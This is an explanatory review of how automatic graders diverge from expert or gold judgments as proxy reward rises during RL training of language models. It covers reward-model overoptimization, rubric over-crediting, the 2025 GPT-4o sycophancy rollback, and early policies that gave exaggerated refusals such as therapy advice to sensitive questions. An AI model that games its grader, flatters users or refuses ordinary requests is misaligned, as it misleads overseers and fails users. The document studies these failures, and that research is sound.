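# Reported declines in grader–expert agreement as proxy reward rises during training

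## What is compared when a grader is checked against a better judge during training?

Grader–expert agreement is the degree to which an automatic grader and a qualified human reach the same verdict on the same text. It matters when training large language models because developers use automatic graders to produce the training signal. A model answers a prompt, a second model or a program scores the answer, and training pushes the first model towards high-scoring answers. In several training runs, scores kept rising after better judges had stopped seeing any improvement, and in some of those runs the better judges saw the answers get worse. The better judge is usually another, stronger model and seldom a human expert, so a reader needs to know which kind of judge was used for each result.

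The *policy* is the language model being trained, and a *checkpoint* is a copy of it saved at a given training step. The *grader* is the automatic judge whose scores serve as the reward. Papers also call it the verifier, the training judge or the proxy judge. Its score is the *proxy reward*, a stand-in for a quality that nobody can compute directly. The *gold judgment* is the more trusted judgment that researchers use to check the grader.

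### How a grader's score changes the policy

At each training step, the policy samples several responses to each prompt in a batch. The grader scores them, and an update to the policy's weights makes the high-scoring responses more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. The grader normally stays fixed throughout training, so if it agrees less with a better judge at step 600 than at step 0, this is because the policy now produces more text on which the grader makes mistakes.

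Graders come in two main kinds. The older is the reward model, a network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-step procedure in which people give feedback on a model's outputs, developers fit a reward model to imitate that feedback, and reinforcement learning then optimizes the policy against the reward model. A reward model returns a single score, without reasons. Developers usually fit it so that the difference between two responses' scores gives the predicted chance that people prefer one to the other. Only differences count in that fit, so the scores have no natural zero.

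The newer kind is a language model with a rubric, a list of written criteria for one particular prompt. In the scheme of Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, each criterion carries a weight, and the grader decides yes or no whether the response meets it. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R(x,y)=\frac{w_1 s_1+w_2 s_2+\dots+w_K s_K}{w_1+w_2+\dots+w_K}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, *K* the number of criteria and *w<sub>k</sub>* the weight of criterion *k*; *s<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the grader marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a medical prompt about the age at which children typically suffer nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Its rubric includes criteria for naming the range of one to four years, giving the peak at two to three years, and keeping the answer brief. With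 invented weights of 5, 3 and 2, a brief response that names the range but omits the peak earns 7 out of 10, or 0.7.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allow negative weights for faults, so a response gains when the fault is absent. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for one overall score. This avoids calculating a total from separate verdicts, but it leaves no verdicts on individual criteria to check.

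The medical rubrics in Yang and colleagues' training data average about 30 criteria, and the policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, so the grader gives about 480 verdicts each time a prompt comes up in training. If a system sends each criterion to the grader separately, the number of requests, and so the cost, grows with the rubric. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) set out to reduce this cost in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), judge calls take up most of the running time. There, as is common, a strong model may write the rubric once, and a cheaper model does the scoring. The grader in these studies is therefore often a weak model, chosen to save money.

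Two algorithms turn the scores into updates. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of them, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO alternates between sampling from the policy and updating it several times on those samples, with a clipped objective that removes the incentive for large changes in any one round. With language models, it needs a second network, typically about the size of the policy, to predict the reward, and the update reinforces whatever gets more reward than predicted. Developers usually add a penalty on KL distance, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point, to limit *overoptimization*, which is training past the point where more proxy reward brings less gold reward.

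Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, does without the second network. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and computes each response's *advantage* from the group's own rewards:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward of response *i*, *r̄* the average reward in the group and *σ* the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Most of the recent rubric studies use GRPO, so this calculation determines which grading errors harm training. For example, if three responses deserve 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, a grader that adds 0.2 to each leaves their advantages unchanged, because the group average also rises by 0.2. But if the grader's only error is to credit the weakest response with a criterion worth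 0.25 that it doesn't meet, that response scores 0.55 and the group average is about 0.48. Training then reinforces the worst response and makes the middle one, which had been exactly average, less likely. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, replayed recorded groups from training and found that correcting a single wrongly credited criterion could flip the sign of a response's advantage.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of grader error, give the general form for pass/fail rewards. Suppose the grader passes bad responses at a rate ρ⁺ and fails good ones at a rate ρ⁻, and nothing else about the response affects its errors. The expected reward is then

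$$\rho^{+}+(1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-})\,r^{*}$$

where *r*\* is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. Subtracting the group average removes the leading ρ⁺. What remains is a weaker signal that still points the right way, as long as the two error rates add up to less than one. This breaks down when the errors depend on something the policy can learn to produce, such as a keyword or a format. It's also possible for harmless generosity to go too far: if every response in a group reaches the same score, the group yields no gradient and the policy learns nothing from it.

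### The kinds of gold judgment and what they cost

Human experts are the most expensive judges because someone qualified has to read each response. Casper and colleagues list the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback as a fundamental limitation of reinforcement learning from human feedback. To plot expert judgments over training, an experimenter has to pay for new ones at every checkpoint, and few have done so.

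Once trained, a larger reward model can score as many responses as an experiment needs, at far lower cost than human experts. Such a model supplied the gold scores for the best-known scaling curves of overoptimization. But it is still a model of human preferences and makes errors of its own.

In some studies, the better judge is a stronger language model. Yang and colleagues trained against GPT-4o-mini and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge, which cost 20 times as much per input token and 25 times as much per output token. They could afford to run it only every 20 steps, on a fixed set of prompts. Other groups use a panel of models to avoid depending on the quirks of one. Mahmoud and colleagues used three leading models from different companies, and ran the panel every 25 steps on 300 test prompts in each of two domains. They call the procedure expensive and out of reach in many settings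 where people deploy such models.

A panel's voting rule also affects the scores. Fan and Yoon count a criterion as met only if all three of their judges agree that it is. The gold score therefore can't exceed the harshest judge's score, which widens its gap from the grader's score even before training begins.

Answer keys and executable tests cost almost nothing per response, but they exist only for tasks with a checkable result. They also make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based mathematics checker with 10.4% false negatives (correct answers it rejected).

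All of these judges can apply the same standard as the grader. A *rubric-free judge* instead compares whole responses without seeing the rubric, so it can also catch faults that the rubric never mentions. In Mahmoud and colleagues' version, three models each read every pair in both orders, for six readings per pair. The cost of any of these substitutes is a separate matter from how closely it agrees with a real expert.

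### Gap, agreement and ranking accuracy

A grader and a gold judge that have scored the same responses can be compared in at least three ways, which papers often conflate. The *proxy–gold gap* is the grader's average score minus the gold judge's average score. *Agreement* is the share of individual verdicts that match. *Ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs of responses that the grader puts in the same order as the gold judge.

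The gap between the grader's and the gold judge's scores is different from their agreement on individual criteria, as an invented example shows. A rubric has 100 equally weighted criteria. Early in training, the grader credits 40 of them and the gold judge credits 30, with 28 in common. Late in training, the grader credits 72 and the gold judge still credits 30, with 29 in common. In a third case, each credits 30, but only 10 of the same ones.

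| | Early | Late | No gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader credits | 40 | 72 | 30 |
| Gold judge credits | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Both credit | 28 | 29 | 10 |
| Only the grader credits | 12 | 43 | 20 |
| Only the gold judge credits | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| Neither credits | 58 | 27 | 50 |
| Agreement | 86% | 56% | 60% |
| Proxy–gold gap (points) | 10 | 42 | 0 |

Between the early and late checkpoints, the policy's proxy reward rises by 32 points while its gold score stays the same. Agreement between the grader and the gold judge falls from 86% to 56%, and almost all of the loss comes from *over-crediting*, where the grader marks a criterion as met and the gold judge does not. The grader misses slightly fewer criteria than before, finding 29 of the 30 that the gold judge credits at the late checkpoint. But the gold judge confirms only 40% of the grader's credits at that point, down from 70% at the early checkpoint.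 Mahmoud and colleagues track a related measure, the exploitation rate, which covers only criteria the policy has newly gained credit for.

In the no-gap case, the verdicts are poor even though the averages match perfectly. The gap is the over-credited share minus the share that only the gold judge credits, while disagreement is the sum of the two, so errors in opposite directions cancel in the gap but not in disagreement. With equal weights, a gap of 42 points therefore rules out agreement above 58%, but a reader can infer very little about agreement from a gap of zero.

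Real data come close to both patterns. Yang and colleagues published a full breakdown for one medical run at step 600, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. The grader credited 87.7% of criteria and the gold judge 48.7%; the grader wrongly credited 41.5% and wrongly refused 2.5%. The gap was therefore 39 points and agreement was 56%, close to the invented late checkpoint. Because almost all the errors were over-credits, a reader could roughly work out either number from the other. Errors can be more balanced before training. When Mahmoud and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on an untrained policy's medical responses, against the majority vote of their panel, it wrongly credited 10.3% of criteria and wrongly refused 6.8%. The gap was only 3.5 points as a share of criteria, but the grader and the panel disagreed on about 17% of verdicts.

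The size of a gap between proxy and gold scores is hard to interpret on its own. A strict gold judge produces a gap even if the policy is doing nothing wrong, and the raw difference between two reward models' scores is meaningless until both are on a common scale, because the scores have no natural zero. Yang and colleagues therefore look at how the two curves move over time instead of the size of the gap. A constant bias in the judge shifts the whole gold curve up or down, but it can't make that curve fall while the proxy curve rises. They concede that a gold judge whose errors change along with the policy could still produce that pattern.

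The numbers in the table don't show ranking accuracy, which requires comparing at least two responses. Suppose the late policy writes a second response to the same prompt, and the gold judge credits it with 25 criteria, compared with 30 for the response in the table. If the grader gives the second response 65 and the first 72, the order is right despite the large gap between the grader's and gold judge's scores, and under GRPO the better response still gets the higher advantage. If the grader instead gives the second response 75, the order is wrong and training reinforces the worse response. The gap on the second response is 40 points in the first case and 50 in the second, so its size barely indicates whether the ranking is right.

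Ranking accuracy ignores how far apart the scores lie, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. They prove that a reward model with perfect accuracy can still make learning arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to all the outputs the policy is likely to produce. Ranking accuracy also counts every misordered pair as equally bad. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), some misorderings are harmless or even useful to training, and ranking accuracy often correlates poorly with the quality of the trained model. The usual benchmarks also contain outputs from other models, so a reward model's accuracy on them may not reflect its accuracy on outputs from the policy being trained.

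Most papers report the gap between proxy and gold scores, or plot both on the same axes, which requires two averages per checkpoint. Measuring agreement requires matching the two judges' verdicts criterion by criterion. Anyone who reports over-crediting already has those data, but papers rarely recompute agreement at each checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues report their candidate graders' agreement only on responses written before training began. Gupta and Joshi likewise found that almost every published error rate in their field is based on a fixed set of outputs. They ask researchers to measure error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

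*VeriCUA* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface, logged every grader verdict during two training runs and compared it with an executable check of the outcome. A grader that worked from a prompt alone matched the check on 77.8% of verdicts, and one with additional training matched it on 81.4%. The trained grader's agreement rate was 4.2 percentage points higher in the first half of training and 3.2 points higher in the second.

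## What did people find when they re-judged the outputs of trained policies?

In the first experiments that trained language models on human preferences, people labeled the data for the reward model and also judged the finished policies. The outputs were short, often summaries of a few dozen words, so researchers could collect new judgments at several stages. These studies date from 2019 to 2023, and their models are far weaker than today's.

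### Labels gathered while the policy trained

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction in a given style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. For each prompt, a labeler picked the best of four outputs. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these picks, then used PPO to train the policy on the reward model's scores.

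The researchers expected a reward model trained only on the original model's outputs to have trouble scoring the policy's text once it had moved away from those outputs. So they kept collecting labels on the current policy's outputs and retrained the reward model 19 times during a run of two million episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one response. Three-quarters of the labels beyond the initial batch had to arrive by the halfway point, and training paused if they were late. Labelers also regularly received validation samples, each with two outputs from the original model and two from the current policy. Their choices gave a running estimate of how often they preferred the current policy's outputs to the original model's.

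The fresh labels made almost no difference on the style tasks. For summarization, labelers preferred the policy trained with fresh labels to one trained on the same number of labels of the original model's outputs, by 64% to 36% on Reddit posts and 65% to 35% on news. But these comparisons were noisy. The Reddit policy trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time.

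The summarization policies trained with 60,000 labels mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source text 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news. Labelers preferred these summaries to the human-written reference summaries 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. But they preferred a simpler baseline, which always copied the first three sentences of the text, to the trained policy by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

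Copied sentences do have the advantage of usually being true. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset themselves and found 26 of the copier's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate the human-written references. But they didn't think accuracy could explain why labelers so strongly preferred the copier's summaries to human-written ones. They concluded that the labelers were judging something other than the quality the model was meant to learn. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and a labeler who mainly checks for copied sentences can work quickly.

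Agreement rates also showed a mismatch between researchers and labelers. On Reddit posts, a researcher and a labeler picked the same summary out of four only 38% of the time, compared with 61% for two researchers and 46% for two labelers. Chance agreement would be 25%. The summaries in this check all came from the original model, so the mismatch existed before any optimization. The policy then learned what the labelers rewarded. Ziegler and colleagues warn that using the same labelers for training and final evaluation is dangerous because it can only show that the policy fits those labelers.

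Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a follow-up by much of the same team, revisited the 2019 labelers' preference for copied text using new, better-trained labelers. On news articles, the new labelers also preferred the first three sentences to the reference summaries. The researchers read 20 cases in which the preference was strong and found it reasonable, because 13 of the reference summaries left out a key point and 10 added information that wasn't in the article. On Reddit posts, however, the new labelers rated simple copying poorly, whereas the 2019 labelers had liked it.

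Collecting labels during training also made the labelers harder to supervise. By the time the labeling company identified a poor worker, the reward model had often already trained on some of that person's labels, and drops in quality often became apparent only after a run had ended. In an earlier version of the task, labelers gave scores from 1 to 10, and their scores drifted as they got used to the changing policy's outputs. This makes human scores hard to compare over training, since the human standard can change as the policy does. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches instead and keeping the reward model fixed between batches.

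### Human preference against predicted preference

Stiennon and colleagues followed that advice. They trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, built like GPT-3, to summarize Reddit posts. They sent labelers large batches of comparisons, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Most batches included some comparisons between the same baseline model and the reference summaries, to detect shifts in the labelers' standards. The preference rate stayed constant within noise.

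When choosing between two summaries, labelers agreed with researchers on 77% (±2 points) of comparisons, and researchers agreed with each other on 73% (±4 points), where chance agreement is 50%. These rates set a rough ceiling on the agreement to expect from any grader. If two careful people differ on about a quarter of the pairs, a reward model that differs from one of them equally often may be no worse a judge. When researchers discussed a pair first, they agreed about 95% of the time, so much of the disagreement came from hasty or difficult choices rather than fixed differences in taste.

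To find out how far they could optimize against a reward model, the researchers trained a range of policies using an early 1.3-billion-parameter version. They varied the KL penalty, so some policies stayed near the starting model and others moved far from it. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries, and the researchers checked whether labelers preferred the policy's summaries as often as the reward model predicted.

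With light optimization, labelers liked the summaries more than before. As optimization increased, human preference diverged from the reward model's predictions, until the policies it rated highest were the ones people liked least. The most extreme policy published with the study, at a KL distance of 250, summarized a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to take up gymnastics with text that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its other summaries followed the same template, with misspellings, pleas for help, and complaints about stubborn people and rejected compromises, though each still gave the rough gist of its post.

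This is the clearest case in which human judges rated a language model's outputs as worse while its reward model's predictions rose. However, the policies were the end points of separate runs with different penalties rather than successive checkpoints of one run. The curve therefore relates human preference to the strength of optimization, and doesn't show the training step at which preference and predictions diverged. The most heavily optimized policy was also much further from the starting model than the policies the team meant to use, which had KL distances of 18 and 14. Labelers preferred both of those to the reference summaries, and the larger model still won about 65% of the time after a correction for summary length.

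Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) later ran a similar experiment with a larger reward model in the labelers' place.

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often their reward models agreed with labelers on individual pairs of summaries. Both summaries in a pair came from the same policy, so a grader could not score well just by recognizing the better policy. The ± figures are standard errors, in percentage points.

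| Source of both summaries | 6.7B reward model and labeler | 1.3B reward model and labeler | Two labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised model | 70.8% ± 1.8 | 65.8% ± 2.0 | 68.6% ± 1.7 |
| 6.7B supervised model | 69.7% ± 1.1 | 67.5% ± 1.1 | 70.8% ± 2.6 |
| 6.7B policy after reinforcement learning | 62.3% ± 2.1 | 57.4% ± 2.0 | 60.4% ± 5.9 |

The larger reward model's agreement with labelers is 7.4 points lower on the trained policy's summaries than on those of the supervised model of the same size. The difference is about three standard errors, so it's unlikely to be chance. Agreement between two labelers is also lower, by 10.4 points. Reinforcement learning narrows the range of a policy's outputs, so two summaries of the same post tend to be similar, which makes it hard for both the reward model and people to choose between them. The estimate of labelers' agreement with each other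 on the trained policy's summaries is too imprecise to show how much of the reward model's drop comes from harder pairs, but it gives no evidence that the reward model did worse than a second labeler would have.

Automatic measures with no human training data did worse. ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, agreed with labelers on about 57% of pairs from the supervised models and 50% of pairs from the trained policy, the rate expected by chance.

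If a grader overrates all of a policy's summaries equally, their order doesn't change, so comparing them with each other can't detect the error. Labelers exposed the overoptimized policies by comparing their summaries with an outside reference. The training data for the reward model behind the trained policy in the table included more than 8,000 comparisons between outputs of earlier reinforcement-learning policies, an advantage that graders often lack.

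### A second preference model, and crowdworkers

Anthropic's first large study of this kind used two different checks. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained dialogue models of up to 52 billion parameters on choices made by crowdworkers, who chatted with a model and picked one of two replies at every turn. The paper calls its reward models preference models. With *r* for a reply's score, the predicted chance that a crowdworker prefers reply A to reply B is

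$$P(A>B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,r(B)-r(A)}}$$

A lead of one point predicts a win rate of 73%, and a lead of two points predicts 88%.

For the cheaper check, the researchers split the comparisons into two halves and trained a preference model on each. The training preference model supplied the reward, while the test preference model only scored the results. Their scores agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the training model gave higher average scores than the test model. Larger preference models were more robust than smaller ones. When the researchers trained policies against small preference models, the 52-billion-parameter model eventually gave the results low scores.

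The test preference model learned from the same crowdworkers as the training model, so it can share any mistake that came from them. For example, the crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, and both models could learn that preference without their scores diverging. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive for this reason. Splitting the data reveals only errors that depend on which half a model was trained on, so human judges might object to a policy's outputs well before sample 150,000.

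For the more expensive check, crowdworkers compared snapshots of the policy from different points in a training run. At each turn of a conversation, two snapshots wrote replies and the crowdworker picked one. The researchers converted the win rates into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players, and compared them with the scores that the preference model predicted. The policy's Elo scores from crowdworkers rose considerably during training, but by much less than the preference model predicted.

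Part of that difference arose because the preference model had scored single replies to ready-made conversations, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the snapshots. When the researchers scored the crowdworkers' own conversations with the preference model, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared. The conversion to a single scale may also have added to it. If snapshot A leads B by two points and B leads C by two, the formula predicts that A beats C 98% of the time, but real preferences needn't add up that neatly. The rest of the difference came from the preference model overrating the policy's replies. Unlike the extreme summarizers of 2020, this policy had improved in people's judgment, though by less than the preference model's scores indicated.

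Earlier in the project, the researchers themselves saw that many policies answered any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated reply, such as advice to seek therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The preference model gave these policies harmlessness scores at the top end of the range in its training data. The team attributed this to optimizing too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and partly fixed it by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

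Bai and colleagues also tested whether a score difference meant the same thing across the whole scale. On held-out comparisons, preference models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, meaning that the predicted win rates matched the crowdworkers' actual choices. But when the researchers kept only pairs in which both replies scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised it. They say this is because good replies are harder to tell apart, the training data contain few of them, and two high-scoring replies tend to have similar scores. Training pushes the policy towards high scores, where the grader is least reliable, even if the policy never learns to exploit a specific mistake.

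The crowdworkers were an imperfect standard. They agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, and the pool of workers changed during the project, probably for the better.

### Retraining the grader on new outputs

If a reward model fails because it was trained on too few outputs like the current policy's, one remedy is to label more of them. Bai and colleagues did this about once a week for five weeks. They let crowdworkers chat with the best policies so far, added 22,000 new comparisons to the data, and trained new preference models and policies from scratch. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's outputs less varied, they deployed several policy snapshots at once to keep the data diverse.

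The final preference model was trained on all the data but was still less accurate on newer material. It predicted the crowdworkers' choice in 74% of held-out comparisons between early models' replies. The figure was 70% for comparisons collected with best-of-*n* sampling, where the system samples *n* replies and shows the one that the preference model scores highest, and 67% for replies from the weekly policies. As with the summaries, a drop of this size can come from replies being closer in quality as well as from a worse grader.

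Newer labels still helped. The researchers trained one policy on about 44,000 early comparisons and another on an equally large mixture of early, best-of-*n* and weekly data, keeping all other settings the same. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

Meta used a similar routine for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023). Annotators supplied more than a million comparisons in weekly batches, and the company trained five successive versions of the policy. The report says reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade" unless the reward model is exposed to the new policy's outputs, so Meta collected new preferences with the latest models before each round of tuning. For this claim, Meta cites earlier work and does not report a measured decline. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) measured accuracy and found that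 it always fell when prompts or responses differed from the training data. The reward models were also overconfident on responses that differed only a little.

*Llama 2* reports that Meta's final helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators less often when their preference between two responses was weaker. On helpfulness pairs, it agreed with them 80.7% of the time when they marked one response "significantly better", 67.5% for "better", 60.9% for "slightly better" and 54.7% when the difference was negligible or the annotator was unsure. The annotators also agreed with each other more often on the clearer pairs. A policy that comes to write uniformly good responses will produce more close pairs, so a falling agreement rate is hard to interpret without the human–human rate on the same pairs. In a separate check, three annotators rated responses on a seven-point scale, and *Llama 2* reports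 that the reward models were well calibrated to their ratings overall.

### The GPT-4o rollback and recent training reports

The best-known case from a commercial product came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. Users found the new version sycophantic. It flattered them and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a Bloomberg report in which a user posing as someone with an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

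According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They hadn't named sycophancy, and the company had no launch test for it. OpenAI gave the favorable results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

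The experts here disagreed with other people as well as with an automatic metric. Thumbs ratings are quick human judgments from users who may enjoy being agreed with. OpenAI also uses them to evaluate its A/B tests, so the test partly repeated the signal that the company had just added to the reward. Ziegler and colleagues had described a similar danger six years earlier, when the same labelers trained and evaluated a model. OpenAI gives no agreement rates or results for successive checkpoints, and the update combined several changes, so we can't tell from this episode how far expert judgment and reward had separated, or how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs signal. The company has since said that it will treat behavior problems as grounds to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good.

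Recent reports on training runs do include human checks of the grader, but often only a single test on a fixed set of outputs, which Gupta and Joshi found to be the practice almost everywhere. For *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), which trains an agent to operate a phone, people labeled 296 recorded attempts at tasks as successes or failures before training began. The model that would later supply the reward matched their labels on 90% of the English tasks and 89% of the Chinese ones. In *ParaAgent* (2026), a study of agents that use several tools in parallel, the grader was tested on 100 reference examples and matched human labels on 89% of verdicts about quality, 83% about faithfulness and 81% about usefulness. These rates are respectable, but they apply to outputs that the policy had not influenced.

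Other teams tracked the grader's score on prompts held out from training. *Rubric-Grounded RL* relies mainly on this check and states that it has no measurements of human agreement yet. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a chat model, the team recorded the reward model's score on held-out prompts every five steps. A rising score on such prompts shows that the policy hasn't merely memorized the training prompts, but the policy may still have learned a habit the grader overrates, since that habit would raise scores on new prompts too.

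*Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting frontier models for national use, gives subject-matter experts a larger role. The developers calibrate their reward judges against experts' preferences. They also score the same responses repeatedly to check whether the differences between responses exceed the judge's own random variation. According to the report, a judge that passes this test can still need expert validation, because it can be consistently wrong.

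*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports a closer human check of outputs from trained policies. Its three authors rated the harmfulness of 150 responses from 11 models trained by reinforcement learning, without knowing the model, the training step or the automatic score. They then compared each rater with the average of the other two, and did the same for the model judge. On Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, the judge scored 0.786 and the human raters 0.807. The judge ranked responses about as well as a person did, but it tended to rate some kinds of response as less harmful than the authors did, so they use it to track relative changes during training, not absolute levels of harm. This judge evaluated the policies and a different one supplied the reward, so the result supports the gold judgment but does not test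 the training grader. The paper also reports agreement only across all 150 responses, not separately for early and late training.

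## How does the gap grow when a larger reward model plays the part of the human?

Stiennon and colleagues needed new human labels for every point on their curve of human preference. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a large reward model in place of human labelers. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimized a policy against the smaller models.

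### The gold model and its imitators

The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model for following instructions. It was trained on human preferences, but in this experiment its scores are correct by definition. A policy wrote pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions, and the response that the gold model scored higher was labeled as preferred. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons. Gao and colleagues held back 10% for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

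They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. They also used best-of-*n*, which doesn't change the policy's weights, with *n* as high as 60,000.

To put the scores on a common scale, the researchers shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. They also rescaled each proxy so that the strength of its predicted preferences matched the gold model's as closely as possible.

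On the horizontal axis they put *d*, the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy. For best-of-*n*, an exact formula gives that distance:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Choosing from 1,000 responses corresponds to a KL distance of about 6 nats, and choosing from 60,000 to about 10. Under PPO without a penalty, KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so *d* grew roughly in proportion to the steps.

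### Where the gold score peaks

The average gold score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-*n*, it followed

$$R=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

and for reinforcement learning

$$R=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The coefficients *a* and *b* depend on the proxy and the optimization method. Roughly, *a* determines how fast the gold score improves and *b* how fast that improvement declines. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it up to *n* = 60,000, and the prediction held. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

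The best-of-*n* curve has slope *a* − 2*bd*, so it peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) with a height of *a*²/(4*b*). With invented values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, the peak is 1.25 at *d* = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses. At *n* = 60,000 the gold score is still 1.16. It returns to its starting level at *d* = *a*/*b* = 5, or 25 nats. That would take about 200 billion responses per prompt, so with coefficients like these, nobody would lose the whole gain through best-of-*n* in practice.

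Reinforcement learning can go much further. Its curve has slope *a* − *b* − *b* log *d*, which is zero at

$$d=e^{\,a/b-1}$$

Substituting this into the formula gives a peak height of *bd*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4, again invented values, the peak is 1.79 at *d* = 4.48, or about 20 nats. The gold score returns to its starting level at *d* = exp(*a*/*b*) = 12.2, or about 148 nats. By the gold model's standard, the policy's responses are then no better on average than before training, although the proxy score has risen throughout.

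Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, but it eventually grew roughly linearly with *d*. If we simplify by assuming that it equals *ad*, the gold score at its peak under best-of-*n* is exactly half the proxy score, whatever the coefficients. The table shows the same calculation for reinforcement learning with *a* = 1. The higher value of *b* represents a small proxy and the lower value a larger one.

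| KL distance (nats) | Proxy score | Gold score, *b* = 0.4 | Gap | Gold score, *b* = 0.3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.52 | 0.72 | 1.70 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 1.79 | 2.68 | 2.46 | 2.01 |
| 50 | 7.07 | 1.54 | 5.53 | 2.92 | 4.15 |
| 106 | 10.30 | 0.69 | 9.60 | 3.09 | 7.20 |
| 148 | 12.17 | 0.01 | 12.16 | 3.05 | 9.12 |

In this example, the gap opens long before the gold score falls. With the smaller proxy, the gap is already larger than the gold score when the gold score peaks. With the larger proxy, the policy is still improving at a gap of 4 points, so a large gap doesn't prove that training has gone too far. The location of the peak is also very sensitive to *b*, moving from 20 nats to 106 when *b* is lowered from 0.4 to 0.3.

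### One riddle, 30,000 answers

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts. Gao and colleagues also published the responses that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected for a single prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| *n* | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rambling text about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
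| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The correct answer appears among the first ten responses, but the proxy then prefers a series of wrong ones. The gap rises from −0.25 for the sponge to 1.23 for the tornado, then falls to 0.40 for the pothole, so a single prompt is weak evidence about the average. The gold model also makes a mistake by scoring the pothole slightly above the sponge, which most people would not do.

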